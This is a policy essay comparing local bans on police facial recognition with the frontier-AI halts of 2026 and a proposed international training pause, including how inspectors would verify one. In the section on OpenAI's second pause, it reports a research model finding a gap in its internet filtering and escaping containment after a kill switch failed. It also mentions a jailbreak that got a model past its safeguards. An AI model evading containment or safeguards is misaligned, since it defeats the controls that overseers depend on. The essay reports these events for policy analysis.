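Helena Moreno, who helped write the 2020 ban and opposed its repeal, is now mayor. On 31 August 2026 the city announced that it would not apply to a federal grant program that pays for police technology if cities help with deportations and meet other conditions (Ludwig 2026, *Trump Wants "Model Cities" With High-Tech Police*). City leaders had considered applying because New Orleans is short of money. The council is not known to have voted since then to authorize live facial recognition or to restore the ban.

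### Virginia's replacement rules

Virginia legislators drafted their ban after police in Norfolk and Virginia Beach used Clearview AI's software without telling city leaders, according to CPO Magazine. The ban took effect in 2021 and covered local and campus police. It did not cover the state police, who had their own system for comparing images, according to Insurance Journal's *Virginia Lawmakers Approve Relaxing Ban on Facial Recognition Technology* (2022).

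In March 2022 Virginia's legislature voted to replace the ban, and the new law took effect that July. The Security Industry Association's *Virginia’s New Rules for Facial Recognition and What They Mean* (2022) reports that majorities of both parties in both chambers voted for the law, including every Black Caucus member in the Senate. The law lets police use facial recognition to identify witnesses, victims, bodies and people they reasonably suspect of a crime. It forbids live tracking, and a match alone is not enough for an arrest or a search warrant. Local departments must adopt the state police's model policy or one at least as strict.

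Virginia also set an accuracy standard, which New Orleans lacked. A federal laboratory must have tested the software and found an error rate of no more than 2 percent in every demographic group, according to Biometric Update's *Virginia facial recognition ban a signature away from being banned*. This rule excludes the least accurate programs, but a program that passes can still fail on a dark or blurred picture, and it can only find people whose photos are in the database.

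Marcia Price, a Democratic delegate, opposed the bill by citing Robert Williams, a Black man whom Detroit police arrested after software wrongly matched his driver's license photo to a shoplifter. According to The Lens, the document that named Williams to the police carried a warning in bold letters that a match is only a lead, and they arrested him anyway. The case shows that a rule to that effect works only if officers look for independent evidence.

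Supporters of the bill cited their own cases. One was an unsolved murder at a cash machine in Falls Church during the ban, in which detectives had little besides photos of a suspect. In another, from before the ban, facial recognition helped clear a man whom an eyewitness had accused of a gang assault. He had been in jail elsewhere at the time, so the jail's records presumably settled the matter. The murder is a better argument for the bill, but as with Barnes's rape case, nobody knows whether a search would have found a match.

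The bill also had well-organized support. Clearview hired six lobbyists, according to the Virginia Mercury. Police chiefs met Governor Glenn Youngkin to argue for the bill, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *SB 741 Support Letter* (2022) urged him to sign it. The ACLU of Virginia's *Oppose Expanding the Surveillance State* (2022), written for a coalition that included defense lawyers and a student network, opposed any police use of the technology, however accurate. Lobbying may have shaped the bill, but the police wanted the technology back anyway, and the votes alone don't show how many legislators the lobbyists persuaded.

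Virginia has no known statewide count of searches, errors and arrests like the one in New Orleans, so it is hard to say whether the new rules have worked.

### California's ban expired

California's three-year moratorium on police use of facial recognition with body cameras began in January 2020. It expired on 1 January 2023 because legislators did not renew it.

California's ban had an end date, so its supporters needed a majority to keep it, whereas opponents in New Orleans and Virginia needed a majority to end theirs. An end date therefore helps a ban's opponents when a legislature is divided or busy. It also makes the end of a ban easy to miss. In October 2023, ten months after the California ban expired, Ng's article still listed it among the limits that states had passed.

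### Effects on crime, arrests and mistakes

No published study appears to have measured how bans on police facial recognition affect crime. A few researchers have instead studied police departments that adopt the technology. Thaddeus Johnson of Georgia State University and colleagues found that arrests of Black adults rose by 55 percent after departments began using it, while arrests of white adults fell by 21 percent, according to Ng. Johnson said he did not have the data to show that facial recognition caused the change. One possible reason is that police search mugshot databases in which Black people are already overrepresented.

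In a later study from 2024, Johnson and other researchers linked adoption to lower rates of violent crime in US cities. Both results have the same limitation. Departments choose when to adopt the technology and may hire officers, buy cameras or change tactics at the same time.

Data from New Orleans alone can't show whether facial recognition reduced violent crime. At the pace of early 2022, the city would have had about 290 murders in a year. A total of that size typically varies by about 17 in either direction by chance, which would hide the effect of any murders that a handful of face searches helped prevent. Violent crime fell there after 2022, when police regained facial recognition, but Reason points out that it also fell in most large American cities that had no live facial recognition.

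The evidence on wrongful arrests consists of individual cases. By May 2025, The Post knew of at least eight Americans whom police had wrongly arrested because of facial recognition. One was Randal Quran Reid, a Georgia man who spent a week in jail after the sheriff's office in Jefferson Parish, next to New Orleans, wrongly matched him to a purse thief in 2022. The office settled his lawsuit in 2025. In New York, police arrested Trevis Williams in April 2025 in a public lewdness case. The Chief reported in *NYPD facial recognition practices face new scrutiny in watchdog report* that Williams is 6 feet 2 inches tall and says the man police wanted was 5 feet 6.

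These cases aren't enough to calculate an error rate, because nobody knows how many face searches American police run. The true number of wrongful arrests is also probably higher, since police often leave face searches out of their reports. A city that stops its own officers from using face searches presumably prevents some mistakes, but it can't protect its residents from a neighboring department's search.

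### Cities that kept their bans

Violent crime rose in most large American cities in the early 2020s, yet San Francisco, Boston, Portland and Austin did not repeal their bans. Rising crime alone therefore does not explain why New Orleans lifted its ban, although its murder rate was the highest in the country.

Police in New Orleans and Virginia may also have had more to lose from a ban. New Orleans detectives had been sending images of faces to the state since at least 2018, and some Virginia departments had been using Clearview. Police had less reason to campaign for repeal in San Francisco, where they had already stopped testing the technology, and in Pittsburgh, where the ordinance exempted state-run searches.

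Repeal also had unusually broad support in New Orleans. The mayor, the police, a large business coalition and the district attorney who had sponsored the ban all wanted to end it. San Francisco's mayor wanted to give the police more freedom too, but Proposition E did not repeal that city's ban.

Both repeals kept the ban on live facial recognition. In 2025, the Security Industry Association counted at least three states besides Virginia, as well as 19 cities, that also barred their police from using it.

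## Halts on frontier models: stopping the developer rather than the user

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and only a few developers can train them. In June 2026 the US government forced a company to withdraw two of these models, and over the following months two companies halted parts of their own work. These cases are closer to a pause on frontier AI than any city ban is, because they stopped developers rather than users.

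The effect of a halt depends on which stage of development it interrupts. A developer first *pretrains* a model, mainly by having it predict enormous amounts of text. It then applies *reinforcement learning*, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scores well. Staff often use the new model, including for research on its successor, before the company releases it to customers.

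| Halt in 2026 | What stopped | What continued | Who could check | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US order to Anthropic, 12 June to 1 July | All customers' use of two models | Anthropic's older models and, apparently, its training | Any customer | The government lifted it after Anthropic made commitments |
| OpenAI, two weeks, announced 18 August | Reinforcement learning on the latest models it planned to release | Smaller training runs and tests | Apparently nobody outside OpenAI | OpenAI's own decision |
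| OpenAI, 20 September to 1 October | Training, testing and tool use of its most capable models | Apparently work on less capable models | Apparently nobody outside OpenAI | OpenAI's own decision |
| Anthropic, November to at least January | Pretraining of its next model | Other research | Outside evaluators, in principle | Still in force in early December |

### The June withdrawal order

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, received a letter from the US Commerce Department. The letter ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals from its newest and most powerful models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that the order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees.

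Within hours Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone, Americans included. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time. A geoblock like OpenAI's in Italy would not have been enough, because an internet address doesn't reveal citizenship. The full shutdown was also harder to get around, because a VPN doesn't help when a service is closed everywhere.

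The government did not publish its legal basis. Rozenshtein thinks it was most likely the Export Administration Regulations, which control exports of sensitive goods and technology. Under these rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. The Commerce Department can also impose a license requirement by letter, with immediate effect and no public consultation. It had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but had never used export controls to cut off access to an AI model.

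Export-control rules fit a chatbot poorly. A model's weights are clearly technology, but they stay on Anthropic's servers when a customer uses the model, so a control on weights would restrict some of the company's foreign staff but hardly any customers. Some answers might count as controlled technology, for instance if they helped someone carry out a cyberattack. To cut off all foreign users on that ground, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not reliably block such answers. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog objects that Commerce itself had said potential access to technology is not a release of it. In January the House had passed a bill to bring remote use under export controls, which suggests that its supporters thought existing law did not cover it. No court appears to have ruled on the June order.

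The two sides also disagreed about the facts. David Sacks, the former White House AI chief, said that a trusted partner of both the company and the government had found a *jailbreak*, a way to get a model to ignore its safeguards. By his account, Anthropic refused to fix the flaw or withdraw Fable 5. The partner was reportedly Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised concerns that led to the letter. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and had exposed only a few minor software vulnerabilities, which other public models, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find.

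If Anthropic was right, the order did little for security, because an attacker could have used GPT-5.5 instead. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. Ordinary customers therefore had substitutes, including Anthropic's older models, which the order did not name. Security specialists may have lost more. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that the order cut off cyber defenders in partner countries, who would have had no equivalent if Mythos 5 was as far ahead as the government feared. There appear to be no published figures on how many customers switched, or to what.

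Commerce lifted the controls in two steps. On 26 June it let a list of trusted organizations use Mythos 5 and restored access for Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce eased its block on Anthropic's Mythos but major questions remain*. On 30 June it lifted the rest, and both models returned the next day. The German broadcaster DW reported that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity to the government and cooperate on protocols for these and future models. Commerce kept the right to reimpose the controls, much as the Garante had in Italy.

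Anthropic also trained a new filter, which it said blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic redeploys Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US lifts export curbs* relays the company's statement that government testers had found both the new and the earlier safeguards "extraordinarily strong". If Anthropic summarized the testers' opinion of the earlier safeguards accurately, it is hard to see why Commerce needed to withdraw the models from the public, though safeguards that are strong overall can still have one serious weakness.

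The order seems to have influenced OpenAI as well. On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners at the government's request, and the administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July. An executive order of 2 June had stated that nothing in its section on frontier models authorized mandatory licensing. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the government created a licensing system anyway, because a company that has watched a rival lose its best models will treat a request as an instruction. This is plausible, though OpenAI was already showing its plans to the government and might have agreed to the request anyway. In October, four months after the executive order, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that the administration had still not released the framework developers are supposed to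 follow, so the public did not know which models it covered.

### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI announced its first pause on 18 August, apparently after the pause had ended. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for the pause. One was a security incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The other was early evidence that Astra, a model OpenAI was preparing, might have reached "Critical" cybersecurity ability, a danger threshold in the company's safety rules.

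For two weeks, the company paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it planned to release while it strengthened its research systems against attack and extended its monitoring. Right after the Hugging Face incident, it had also stopped research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restarted these case by case.

The disruption was greater than the figure of two weeks implies. On the day of the announcement, OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run and many other jobs involving Astra were still on hold until staff could move them to more secure systems. Smaller training runs and tests continued. OpenAI wrote that the work had caused "great cost and delays" to its research and estimated that monitoring a model added about 20 percent to the computing needed to run it.

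Anthropic had argued days earlier that it did not need to pause its most capable models as long as its safeguards held, citing a 186-page risk report. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* notes that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping development.

OpenAI's second pause was broader and had a more alarming cause. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that on 20 September a research model in training found a gap in the filtering meant to keep it off the internet, and that the kill switch failed. The model reached a public chatbot service. OpenAI then halted training, testing and tool-based use of its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), published while the pause was still under way. Customers appear to have kept access to ChatGPT.

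The pause lasted until 1 October. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes what the company changed. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. During the pause, OpenAI also published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which proposes that developers be required to document the safety of a frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. The paper describes a full *safety case*, a structured argument from evidence like those used in aviation, as a goal to work towards.

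Unlike in Italy, where the Garante had set the terms, OpenAI set its own conditions in 2026 and decided when to resume the runs. No outside body is known to have confirmed that the runs stopped or to have approved their restart. There is some reason to believe the company's account, since many employees would have known if it was false, and admitting that a model had escaped its controls was bad publicity.

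### Anthropic's delay

On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) says the company wanted time to better secure the model's weights and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision.

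The delay is much narrower than a pause on AI development, and Anthropic's other research continues. In the same essay, Amodei called such a pause "both infeasible and undesirable." He argued that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that developers can build it safely, but that they need to slow down at this stage.

Readers on the forum LessWrong soon asked whether anyone could verify the delay. In the comments on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), one reader suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining a model and be moving on to the next stage, as it would have anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. Pretraining comes in rounds, so a gap between two runs is weak evidence of a delay unless outsiders know when the second was due to start.

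Anthropic is better placed than most companies to settle this because it has begun to host outside evaluators with roughly the access of an employee. These evaluators could compare the original schedule with what the company's computers are doing, but they do not appear to have published anything about the delay.

### Why six weeks may cost only two or three days

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that Anthropic's delay would postpone dangerous AI capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026) published the estimate on 1 December in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* and noted that Anthropic was not stopping its research and development.

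In a simplified example, delaying pretraining by six weeks sets Anthropic back by only a few days. During the delay, its researchers keep finding better ways to train models, with help from the models they already have. When pretraining starts in January, it can use those improvements, so the new model arrives later but is better than one started in November would have been. The company loses the help the new model would have given its researchers for those six weeks. If that model would have made research 5 percent faster, the loss is 42 × 0.05, or about two days of progress. At 7 percent, it is about three days.

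The AI Futures Project's model is far more complicated, and Lifland thinks it slightly underestimates this delay. The group also takes a side in the debate, since it wants AI research paused as soon as possible and regards Amodei's measures as too weak. The reasoning is still sound if a lab's progress depends mostly on research that continues through the delay. The delay would set the lab back more if researchers needed the new model for their next discoveries, or if the computers set aside for pretraining had no other good use in the meantime.

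Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. This is compatible with Lifland's estimate, since a company can lose six weeks of its lead over competitors while the date at which dangerous AI arrives barely changes. If a rival builds it first, Anthropic's delay might not change that date at all. The estimate also doesn't measure how well Anthropic will use the time. If six weeks of security work keeps a thief from copying the weights, the delay does more good than postponing dangerous AI by two or three days would.

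### Halting release and halting training

The June order stopped customers from using two finished models and apparently left Anthropic free to train the next ones. It could still have slowed research, because foreign employees lost access for two weeks. Rozenshtein pointed out that those employees might include the people needed to fix the flaw that worried the government.

Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues that blocking dangerous releases is a poor way to slow AI down. A company that releases nothing can still discover better training methods, which others may steal. Westover also compares waiting for a dangerous model to braking only at the edge of a cliff. The argument is convincing if the danger comes from what happens inside the company, as it did when OpenAI's research model got out in September. It is weaker if the main worry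 is what customers might do with a model, since withdrawing the model stops that at once. Outsiders can also see whether a model is on sale, but they would need access to developers' computers or records to verify a wider pause on training.

Amodei has proposed a measure between the two. After training a much more capable model, a company would wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve later models. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tests both lengths in the AI Futures Project's model, which Lifland also used.

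| Measure | Milestone | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| One six-week delay to pretraining | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | AI research fully automated | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60- to 90-day wait | AI research fully automated | About 2 months | Lifland |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |

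A 14-day wait adds more delay in total than a single six-week pause because it applies to each new model. The estimates assume that the company keeps the wait in place throughout the period of rapid progress, and Anthropic has so far adopted it only as an experiment. Even the longer waits delay progress by months rather than years, because researchers carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Outsiders would also find it hard to check whether a company is observing the wait, since it applies to what the company's own staff do with a model that may not yet be public.

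## What local bans can and cannot show about a pause on frontier AI

In a pause on frontier AI, several states or developers would agree to stop or limit the training of more capable models. This has never happened; the halts of 2026 each involved a single company and its own models. Predictions about a pause therefore have to draw on other restrictions, and local bans are among the few real attempts to keep people from using an AI system they wanted.

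### What a pause would stop

The mildest proposal, an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, calls only for preparation. Employees of frontier AI companies published it on 28 July 2026, with 1,324 signatures by the count that the programmer Simon Willison quoted. According to Fortune (2026), the letter states that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and asks the US government to support an international effort to build them. Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the signatories were not yet asking anyone to slow down.

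In September, Anthropic's chief executive called for slower gains in what models can do, so that work on their risks could keep up (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues 2026) uses "pacing" to mean controlling when developers build AI above a chosen level of ability, in one country or worldwide.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, has drafted a much stricter plan. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and Barnett, 2026) proposes a treaty that the United States and China would sign first. It would limit the computing used to train any one model, counted in arithmetic operations, or FLOP. MIRI's summary of the plan, published under the same title, suggests monitoring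 training runs above 10²² operations and forbidding those above 10²⁴. By outside estimates, training OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, used about 20 times as many operations as the upper limit.

A run of that size takes a lot of hardware. An Nvidia H100 in heavy use performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. At that rate, a thousand chips would reach the upper limit in about 29 days, while eight would need almost ten years.

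Other plans are looser or cover fewer countries. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) would allow training above a threshold under strict oversight, and would let a network of national AI safety institutes pause development if the risks were unacceptable. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a US bill to pause AI development and ban systems that match or exceed human thinking, with 20-year prison terms for violators, according to a post quoted in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Marcus, 2026). Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long called for AI regulation, thinks a temporary pause may be necessary but opposes a permanent ban by one country.

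### Two arguments about the local record

Few writers directly compare local bans with a pause on frontier AI. ISACA, an association of IT auditors, noted that Italy's order of March 2023 came two days after an open letter calling for a moratorium on more powerful models, but saw no causal link. Toyama (2019), in *Bring on the Technology Bans*, took the first city bans on facial recognition as a sign of how the public might respond to later AI. Governing's *How Should Government Regulate Emerging Technology?* suggests that the facial recognition bans that were overturned hold lessons for technologies that are not yet widespread. These comparisons are brief, so readers have to piece together the two main arguments from people who wrote mostly about either local bans or a pause.

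The pessimistic argument is that people get around bans on useful software and notice the disruption at once, that such bans soon end, and that a pause on training would go the same way. Bolici and colleagues supported part of this argument, concluding from Italy's case that such bans are likely to be unpopular and ineffective. An article from Bocconi University in Milan raised similar doubts, citing the reported rush to download VPNs. A week after Italy's suspension began, Adam Thierer, a policy analyst who opposes most AI regulation, called bans "crushing" and pauses "unworkable" on the blog Technology Liberation Front (2023).

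A 2023 Brookings article opposed a training moratorium, arguing that the US government would not raid companies as it had raided bars under Prohibition, and that opponents would immediately challenge a moratorium in court. Security researcher Muhammad Amir makes a similar argument about international controls in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*. Amir writes that capability "migrated rather than disappeared" when Washington restricted sales of advanced chips to China. Within a year, a Chinese company was making chips that the controls were meant to block.

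The opposing view is that local bans failed for reasons that don't apply to training. The bans tried to keep many users from a product that was still available in neighboring jurisdictions, whereas only a few developers can train a frontier model, and they need scarce chips and large data centers. MIRI emphasizes in its summary that the chips are expensive and specialized, and that frontier work takes thousands of them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that a small number of companies make them.

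Anton Leicht, a policy writer who opposes a pause, concedes much of this. In *Press Play To Continue*, he says that shutting down the supply chain behind frontier AI would be "costly, but not strictly speaking impossible". His objections are mainly political. He thinks a pause is unlikely to become law. If its supporters did get their way, he expects they would settle for a national moratorium and put off the treaty, and that the chips, money and talent would then move abroad.

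### The cases side by side

| Feature | School blocks | Italy's suspension of ChatGPT | City facial recognition bans | Proposed training pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parties bound | Students and staff, hundreds of thousands of them in the largest districts | One company | Each city's police and other agencies | A few developers, the owners of large chip clusters and at least two rival governments |
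| Visibility of the forbidden act | High on school devices, low on phones | High, since anyone in Italy could check whether the site was closed | Low until someone obtains the emails | High for large training runs, low for small experiments |
| Substitutes outside the ban | Phones and home computers | The same chatbot through a VPN, and other chatbots | Other agencies and private camera networks | Countries that have not signed, and secret projects |
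| Penalties | Usually none for switching devices | Fines of up to €20 million, and prison terms | Weak; in San Francisco, mainly a court order to comply | Undecided; proposals include sanctions and prison terms |
| Who bears the cost | Students and teachers | Users in Italy, and OpenAI | Police, and possibly victims of unsolved crimes | Developers, investors and people who would have gained from better models |
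| Conditions for ending | None written in 2023; a review in 2026 | A written list | Usually none, so a ban lasts until a repeal vote | Disputed |

The claim that bans soon end is the weakest part of the pessimistic argument. New York's first school block and Italy's ban did end soon, but four of the best-known city bans have no known repeal after six years or more. The two bans that ended fastest took a popular product away from people who were already using it, which a training pause need not do. The 2025 version of MIRI's treaty was designed to preserve access to current AI applications, so most people would miss out only on future improvements.

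That makes a revolt by ordinary users less likely. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) quotes an AP-NORC poll from early October in which 64 percent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. The pressure to end a pause would come instead from developers, investors and people with savings in technology shares. Leicht expects a ban on building data centers to crash the AI market, which would hurt anyone with such savings. Developers and investors are also far better organized than the New Yorkers who wanted ChatGPT back on school laptops. Amazon's lobbying over Portland's rule for private businesses is a small local example.

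A pause on frontier training would be harder to get around than the local bans were, which supports optimism about a pause. A user in Italy could turn on a VPN in minutes, and a San Francisco detective needed only one email. A developer who wanted to move training to another country would need chips and somewhere to run them. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) reports that the fastest construction of a frontier data center so far took about four months, and that the fastest plan for a one-gigawatt data center allows 12 months. A few months is short, but it gives other governments a chance to notice and respond.

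Having only a few parties to watch is an advantage, but a pause meant to prevent a catastrophe could fail because of one developer. A school's ban, by contrast, still works for nine-tenths of students if the other tenth get around the filter. Suppose five developers are able to build a dangerous model, and each has an independent 5 percent chance per year of secretly breaking the pause. The chance that all five comply for five years is 0.95²⁵, or about 28 percent. If the yearly chance is 1 percent, it rises to about 78 percent. A pause therefore needs very high compliance, and nobody has measured compliance with any of the local bans.

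However, breaking a pause in secret is much slower than training in the open. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Aaron Scher of MIRI (2026) makes an informal guess that a legal prohibition would cut total effort on frontier research to 1 to 10 percent of its earlier level. If progress fell in proportion, a year's worth would take 10 to 100 years. Scher calls the estimate of 1 to 10 percent speculative. It would also be far too low if AI systems took over most of the research, because losing human researchers would no longer slow the work.

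The local cases also provide little evidence about the effect of penalties, because theirs were so weak. San Francisco's police broke the city's ban, and the city imposed no penalty. In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher considers sanctioning states that break a treaty, and even destroying their infrastructure. The behavior of school districts and city councils can't show how national governments would respond to such threats.

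Arms control is a closer match for a training pause, since both bind a few rival states and cover large, costly objects. Finke cites the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the size of warships and the caliber of their guns. No party could leave for around 14 years. Several broke the treaty in spirit or outright, and it ended after Japan gave notice that it would withdraw. The result was mixed, but the treaty lasted much longer than most of the bans in the pessimists' argument.

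### How inspectors would check a training pause

Inspectors would start by finding the chips. Few companies make advanced AI chips, so their records could help locate a large share of those already sold. *Mechanisms to Verify* describes how the chips could then be tracked, either through visits by inspectors or through secure features built into the chips. In June 2025 it estimated that those features were at least two years away, so a pause that began soon would have to rely on visits, and governments would have to agree to them.

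Inspectors would then need to know what the chips were doing. Scher lists 28 measures, some of which would prevent violations rather than detect them. The table shows some of the main measures.

| Measure | What it would reveal | Precedent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of training code on known chips | Training that uses new, forbidden methods | Companies' own automated code checks | Misses chips that inspectors don't know about |
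| Full-time auditors at developers | Breaches in daily work | Resident inspectors at US nuclear plants since 1978 | Covers only declared organizations |
| Records that developers hand over on request | Past code changes, meetings and use of computing | Chemical Weapons Convention | Weaker evidence than an auditor on site |
| Signed statements from several employees | Knowing breaches, if staff are honest | Executives' certification of US company accounts | Little use against a skilled violator |
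| Protected and paid whistleblowers | Secret projects | US financial regulator's program, which has paid over $2 billion since 2010 | Someone inside has to come forward |
| Inspections at short notice | Activity at suspected sites | Chemical Weapons Convention | No state has ever used this right |

Developers would worry about their trade secrets. Scher suggests that software could scan their code and report only possible violations to human inspectors. Governments would have to be confident that the software worked and that developers had given it all their code.

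Reviewing training on known chips would also hinder secret projects. A small hidden team might discover a better method, but the team would need a large cluster to build a frontier model with it, and most large clusters would be under inspection.

Scher thinks that whistleblower programs, interviews, ordinary intelligence work and signed statements would be straightforward to introduce, while checks on what chips are doing need much more research. The hardest problem is secret data centers. A 2025 study that Scher cites found that about half of the new methods behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips to develop. Scher knows of no way to find every cluster of that size in the world. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers eventually need more chips and become easier to detect. Inspectors could therefore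 police the training of large models far better than the invention of new methods.

Some mechanisms for outside checks are beginning to appear in the United States, though for purposes other than a pause. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX signed a one-page safety agreement at the White House that calls for internal controls and outside auditors. The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) notes that the agreement states no consequences for companies that ignore it, though President Trump called it "morally binding". Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomed the agreement as a step toward self-regulation that left other questions open.

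The six companies have since agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December and have set dates in January for control standards and board reviews, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). Amodei has proposed legislation that would go further. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the five principles for legislation in his November essay, which include outside evaluators like those Anthropic has begun to host.

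### Objections and replies

A fixed limit on computing becomes less strict as algorithms improve, because developers need fewer operations to get the same ability. If the computing needed for a given ability halved every year, then after five years a limit of 10²⁴ operations would allow a model as capable as one that needs 32 times as many operations today, which is more than GPT-4 took. The treaty in MIRI's *Summary* (2026) would therefore restrict some research as well as training, and its council could change the limits over time.

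Restricting research closes the gap in theory, but it has a serious drawback. Inspectors can count chips without reading anyone's work, but to enforce a ban on research they would have to judge ideas. Scher warns that governments could misuse such powers for surveillance or political repression. The treaty's drafters think their plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it now, but they admit that advances in AI could weaken it. That possibility is the most serious technical objection to a long pause, though it matters much less for a pause of a year or two.

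Open-weight models are another difficulty, because no treaty can recall a model's weights once a developer has published them, and anyone with enough chips can run and adapt the model. Because DeepSeek had published its weights, other companies remained free to offer its models in Italy after the order against DeepSeek. But a pause aims to stop models from becoming more capable, and copying an old model does not by itself produce a more capable one. States could also forbid developers to publish the weights of models above a certain level of capability.

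The reply gets weaker as published models improve, especially if they can do AI research themselves. In a passage StanislavKrym quotes from Amodei's November essay, Amodei writes that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, and Chinese companies publish many of their weights. Each year that a pause is delayed would leave better models in circulation. An agreement on publication would also be contentious. Willison reports that when the dispute over open weights flared up in July, Anthropic insisted it had never called for banning them.

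Governments might also continue a military project in secret. Amir argues that you "cannot inspect a model the way you inspect a reactor". The history of weapons treaties gives some support to this worry. Finke notes that President Boris Yeltsin of Russia admitted that his country had violated the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectorate.

Amir is right about models and small experiments, which leave little trace. But he gives too little weight to data centers, since training a frontier model at 2026 scale takes a large building full of scarce chips and a lot of electricity. A secret project would also need specialists. Scher estimates that tens of thousands of people worldwide have skills relevant to frontier development, and some of those who joined a secret project might report it. If AI systems come to do most of the research, a government could run such a project with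 far fewer people, and whistleblowers would be much less useful.

Rivalry between the United States and China makes a pause on frontier AI harder. China has called the American push for pacing a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*. An expert told CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) that a slowdown could be harder to negotiate than Cold War nuclear treaties. Brookings (2026) described a widening divide between the two countries at the summer's AI summits. Leicht adds that even one country outside a treaty could become a haven for the industry.

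Whether inspections could overcome this distrust depends on what each government wants most. Suppose a government values a joint pause at 10, racing while its rival pauses at 8, a race at 4, and pausing while its rival races at 0. It does better by pausing if it is more than two-thirds sure that its rival will pause too, and good inspections could provide that assurance. If it values racing alone at 12 instead of 8, it will break the pause even if it is certain that its rival will comply, unless other states can punish it.

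Lifland and his colleagues argue that a slowdown by the United States alone would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and fewer advances to steal. This is plausible, but Chinese companies would presumably copy less as they caught up. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research and development immediately, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If that failed, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing to China. He thinks making superintelligence safe would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead. The campaign group PauseAI (2024) similarly wants individual countries to act at once but does not expect any of them to keep a long pause unless others join.

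Some writers question the premise of the rivalry objection. An essay in Lawfare criticizes the idea that AI is a race to win at all costs. Another, on the legal site Verfassungsblog, argues that the usual pessimism about restraint may be too strong, given the history of other technologies. These are good reasons to try negotiating, but neither essay explains how a government could find out whether its rival has stopped.

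Koopman and Frazier, who oppose a pause on building data centers, raise a different objection. They write in Jewish World Review that "you cannot design institutions for technology you've frozen", because problems come to light only through use. That would be a strong argument against withdrawing AI from the public, but it is weaker against a training pause, since people would keep using existing models and discovering their problems.

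### Design lessons for a pause

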